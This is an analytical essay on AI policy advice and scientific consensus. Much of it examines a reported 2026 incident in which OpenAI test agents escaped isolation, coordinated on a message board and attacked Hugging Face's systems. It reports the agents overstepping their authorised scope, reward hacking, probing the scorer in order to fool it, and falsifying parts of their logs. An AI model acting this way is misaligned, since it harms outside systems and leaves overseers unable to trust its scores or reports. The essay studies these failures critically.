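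One objection is that NeurIPS is a place for science and should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that it already publishes work on AI policy, that its scope has always expanded, and that he would limit the effort to questions that require scientific expertise. One of his examples is which tests of an AI model count as state of the art. The EU's AI Act requires developers to meet that standard, but there is no agreed definition of it. Another is whether laws should use computing power to decide which models to cover. Some researchers favour such thresholds, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures. An agreed answer would have been useful in the dispute over SB 1047, which used computing power and training cost to decide which models to cover.

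Another objection is that AI researchers disagree too much. Bommasani answers that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely before they reached a consensus, and that people with opposing views can still agree on better measurements or on how to reduce an uncertainty. This is persuasive for questions about whether a test is valid, but less so for the chance of extinction, because climate scientists could compare their models with decades of temperature records and AI researchers have nothing similar.

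He also acknowledges that the AI industry helps fund and run the conference, but thinks organisers could handle this as they handle conflicts of interest in peer review. That seems optimistic, since a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while a large share of participants might work for companies that a threshold would cover.

Bommasani's choice of topics fits the expertise of the people who attend NeurIPS. Machine-learning researchers are the right people to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to. They have no special authority on how an employer will use AI or how a terrorist group would run a laboratory, and a vote by 16,000 of them on those questions would carry no more authority than a vote by 40.

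### Consensus against a list of views

A consensus statement is useful to a country with no AI laboratory and few people who could test a model. The UN panel reports that most countries are in this position. A commentary from Fudan University, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the panel for replacing competing opinions with an evidence-based consensus. If the panel had only listed opinions, each government could have picked the one it already preferred.

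The danger is that a consensus can change a decision by leaving out a minority. Return to the invented measure from the section on extinction probabilities, which was worth its cost if the chance of a disaster was above 2%. Suppose that nine members of a panel put the chance at 1% and the tenth puts it at 30%. All ten can sign a statement that the chance is at least 1%, and a government that reads this as the panel's estimate will reject the measure. The average of the ten estimates is

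(9 × 1% + 30%) / 10 = 3.9%,

and a government that used the average would adopt it.

The average isn't always the better guide. If the tenth member has made a mistake, the government should reject the measure, but if that member is the only one who has tested the relevant system, even the 3.9% average may be too low. Reporting only that "estimates range from 1% to 30%" hides the nine-to-one split and the reasons for it. The government needs to know how many members hold each view, what evidence they rely on, and what finding would change their minds.

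The panel's passage on economic growth comes close to this, because it gives a median, the extremes and the source of the disagreement. The panel could do the same for its own members by asking each for a private estimate before any discussion, then publishing the spread with their reasons. Saeri and colleagues similarly collected anonymous estimates from 272 experts, so it would be practical for 40. The numbers would describe the panel rather than the whole field, since the UN chose its members partly for balance between regions and genders. Campaigners would quote whichever extreme suited them, but they can already do that with statements like Coxon's, which don't include a count of how many experts agree.

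## The Hugging Face breach: one record, several readings

In September 2026, the UN panel issued its first brief on a single subject, a breach that had happened in July. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's computers had recorded most of what the agents did and wrote, so there was far more direct evidence about the breach than there is about the risk of extinction. Specialists still disagreed about what the evidence meant, and most of them had not seen the records.

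### The agreed facts

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through one specified weakness. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. But the agents got online and exchanged messages, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

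### Looking for answers or studying the scorer

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. It calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents.

The logs support the part about impossible tasks. No model had ever answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks correctly, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

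(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

The word "outlier" has weaker support, because the breach looks like one only when it is described narrowly. The exact combination may have been rare, but OpenAI also reports that reward hacking occurs in all leading language models, that cheating increased during the training that produced the research model, and that agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

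Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents knew how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they mistakenly believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. (OpenAI had not included that check.) Stolen answers would therefore have seemed of little use to them, while information about the scorer might have helped them fool it.

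To test this, the investigators had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 showed both. The analysis judged the scorer to be the main interest for around 60 agents, and solutions or records for roughly 30. So the two reports disagree more about which interest was the main one than about what the agents wrote.

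Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these classifications carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for the analysis. Its analysis tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent under review, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

What a developer should fix depends on which motive came first. Removing broken tasks and keeping solutions offline would help with agents that look for answers. If agents try to fool the scorer, the developer also has to ask whether its scores and logs are reliable. Comparing the two reports gives some reason to question the scores. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but OpenAI's figures imply that models have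 answered 78% of the tasks correctly. If the estimate is right, models have received credit for roughly 70 to 160 tasks they could not have solved as intended. Either the estimate is too high or cheating had already inflated the scores, and an adviser would need the logs to determine which.

### What counts as a goal

The logs contain text that the agents produced before acting. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were also attacking them. Calling this the agent's motive assumes that the text reflects whatever produced the action. This is a reasonable working assumption about language models, but reading more such logs can't confirm it.

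The UN panel avoids part of this problem by defining goals through behaviour. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel describing misalignment as a capable system's actions consistently working together towards something that conflicts with the user's intentions. By this definition, the logs are good evidence of a misaligned goal, whether or not the agents felt or wanted anything. Hundreds of them worked for days to fool a scorer, which nobody had asked them to do.

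The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), also makes a claim about where the agents' goal came from. It gives neglected cybersecurity as the default interpretation, but the panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own". OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded cheating, so one could also say that the agents were pursuing a passing score, as training had taught them to, and cheated to get it. Whether that goal counts as the agents' own depends on whether one compares it with what the developers intended or with what the training rewarded.

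Several agents risked failing their tasks to collect information for the others, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing its own score. However, some of them had little to lose because they believed the scorer would reject their work anyway, and another agent abandoned a similar experiment because it might spoil its result. OpenAI thinks the cooperation carried over from training in which agents worked together through an official tool. Researchers could test this by training a similar model without the tool and giving it the same tasks.

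The panel also writes that the agents went to "extreme lengths to conceal the evidence". Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and that about 7% falsified small parts of them. But the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to hide anything from people, and OpenAI found much the same. A legislator who took "conceal" to mean hiding evidence from OpenAI's staff would believe more than the logs show. The logs still aren't reassuring, since only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

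### The case for blaming the engineering

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the talk of rogue machines distracts from OpenAI's neglect of basic engineering. She says attributing intent to the models suits the company because it shifts blame and makes the product look powerful. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly argues that words such as "wanting" carry assumptions about sentience and draw attention away from human failures. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the breach a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would prefer accounts that read like an air-crash report.

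The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's own chronology. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service and took it offline. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, a conclusion that doesn't require a theory of machine goals.

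Khlaaf also claims that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the breach. This is harder to establish, because the agents exploited previously unknown flaws, though a stricter network might still have contained them. Her suspicion about OpenAI's motives is fair, but METR, which sells no models, also describes the agents as having reasons. A failure of alignment does not excuse OpenAI either, since it trained the agents. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

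The breach required both agents that would exceed their instructions and an environment that let them. People who argue about which was the real cause are partly arguing about what to fix first. OpenAI offers some reassurance about the agents, reporting that their tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. How much that helps depends on how many agents are running. If each of *n* agents independently has a chance *p* of breaking out, the chance that at least one does is

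1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *p* is one in 10,000 and OpenAI runs 20,000 agents (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one breakout is then 86%. Reducing *p* a hundredfold lowers that chance to 2%, but running two million agents brings it back to 86%. Better-behaved agents would therefore make containment less urgent in a small test, but not necessarily in a product that millions of people use.

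### Who saw which records

Some early readings of the breach were wrong because evidence was missing. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent was not trying to break things and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A month later, Wijk and colleagues published excerpts in which agents acknowledged that they were not authorised to attack Hugging Face. Carreira may have described the visible behaviour accurately, but the agents' written reasoning was better evidence of what they knew.

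The table shows what the main assessments drew on.

| Who | Evidence | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Logs of the attack, its own network and the models' training | Investigating itself |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the main message board | Six days on OpenAI's premises, with an agreed list of questions |
| UN panel | Both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | Dependent on what others had disclosed |

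The second investigation shows how much access matters even to experts. OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler rule meant to capture every agent that had used the main message board. Their expertise hardly changed over those two weeks, but the new evidence led them to revise their report substantially after each return visit. For example, they had thought a word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned on the third visit that it was usually an agent's name.

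OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside researchers' report. It allowed them to print 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had more than 100, and they changed some of the emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. They state that the report discloses any removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit to worrying that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by the conclusions. These are reasons to read the report's praise for OpenAI's openness with some caution, but not to reject its findings.

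The most serious limit was that the agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. The UN panel's graver concern is about training, so it depends heavily on the evidence from this incident that outsiders did not check. OpenAI says it reviewed millions of training and test runs, and its conclusions may well be right, but readers cannot check them.

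METR had proposed more extensive independent investigations, according to The Decoder. These would look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's countermeasures address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Without the access such investigations require, a good specialist can draw only limited conclusions. An expert named Saxe told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, but acknowledged that he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

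### What officials had to go on

The UN panel's brief is a second-hand technical assessment by an official body. According to the panel's page about it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and sets out options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power instead of making recommendations. The brief is therefore closer to Pielke's honest broker than the panel's July report was. On the day it appeared, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction, and the UN Secretary-General noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*). Verification would address the problem of access if companies had to let the institution's staff see their records.

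The incident led to questions from the US Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to "ban superintelligence", according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The two August reports are of limited use in judging such a ban, because whether one is justified depends on what more capable systems would do and how much risk is tolerable. They are much more useful for establishing what OpenAI knew and when, because the company itself conceded the dates. A Senate committee or the Federal Trade Commission could examine that question with lawyers and a few security engineers. To judge whether OpenAI's changes to training will work, either would need the training records and people who can interpret them.

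Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing done before a model goes on the market. If he is right, European regulators were not entitled to a report and would have had to wait for the company to decide what to disclose.
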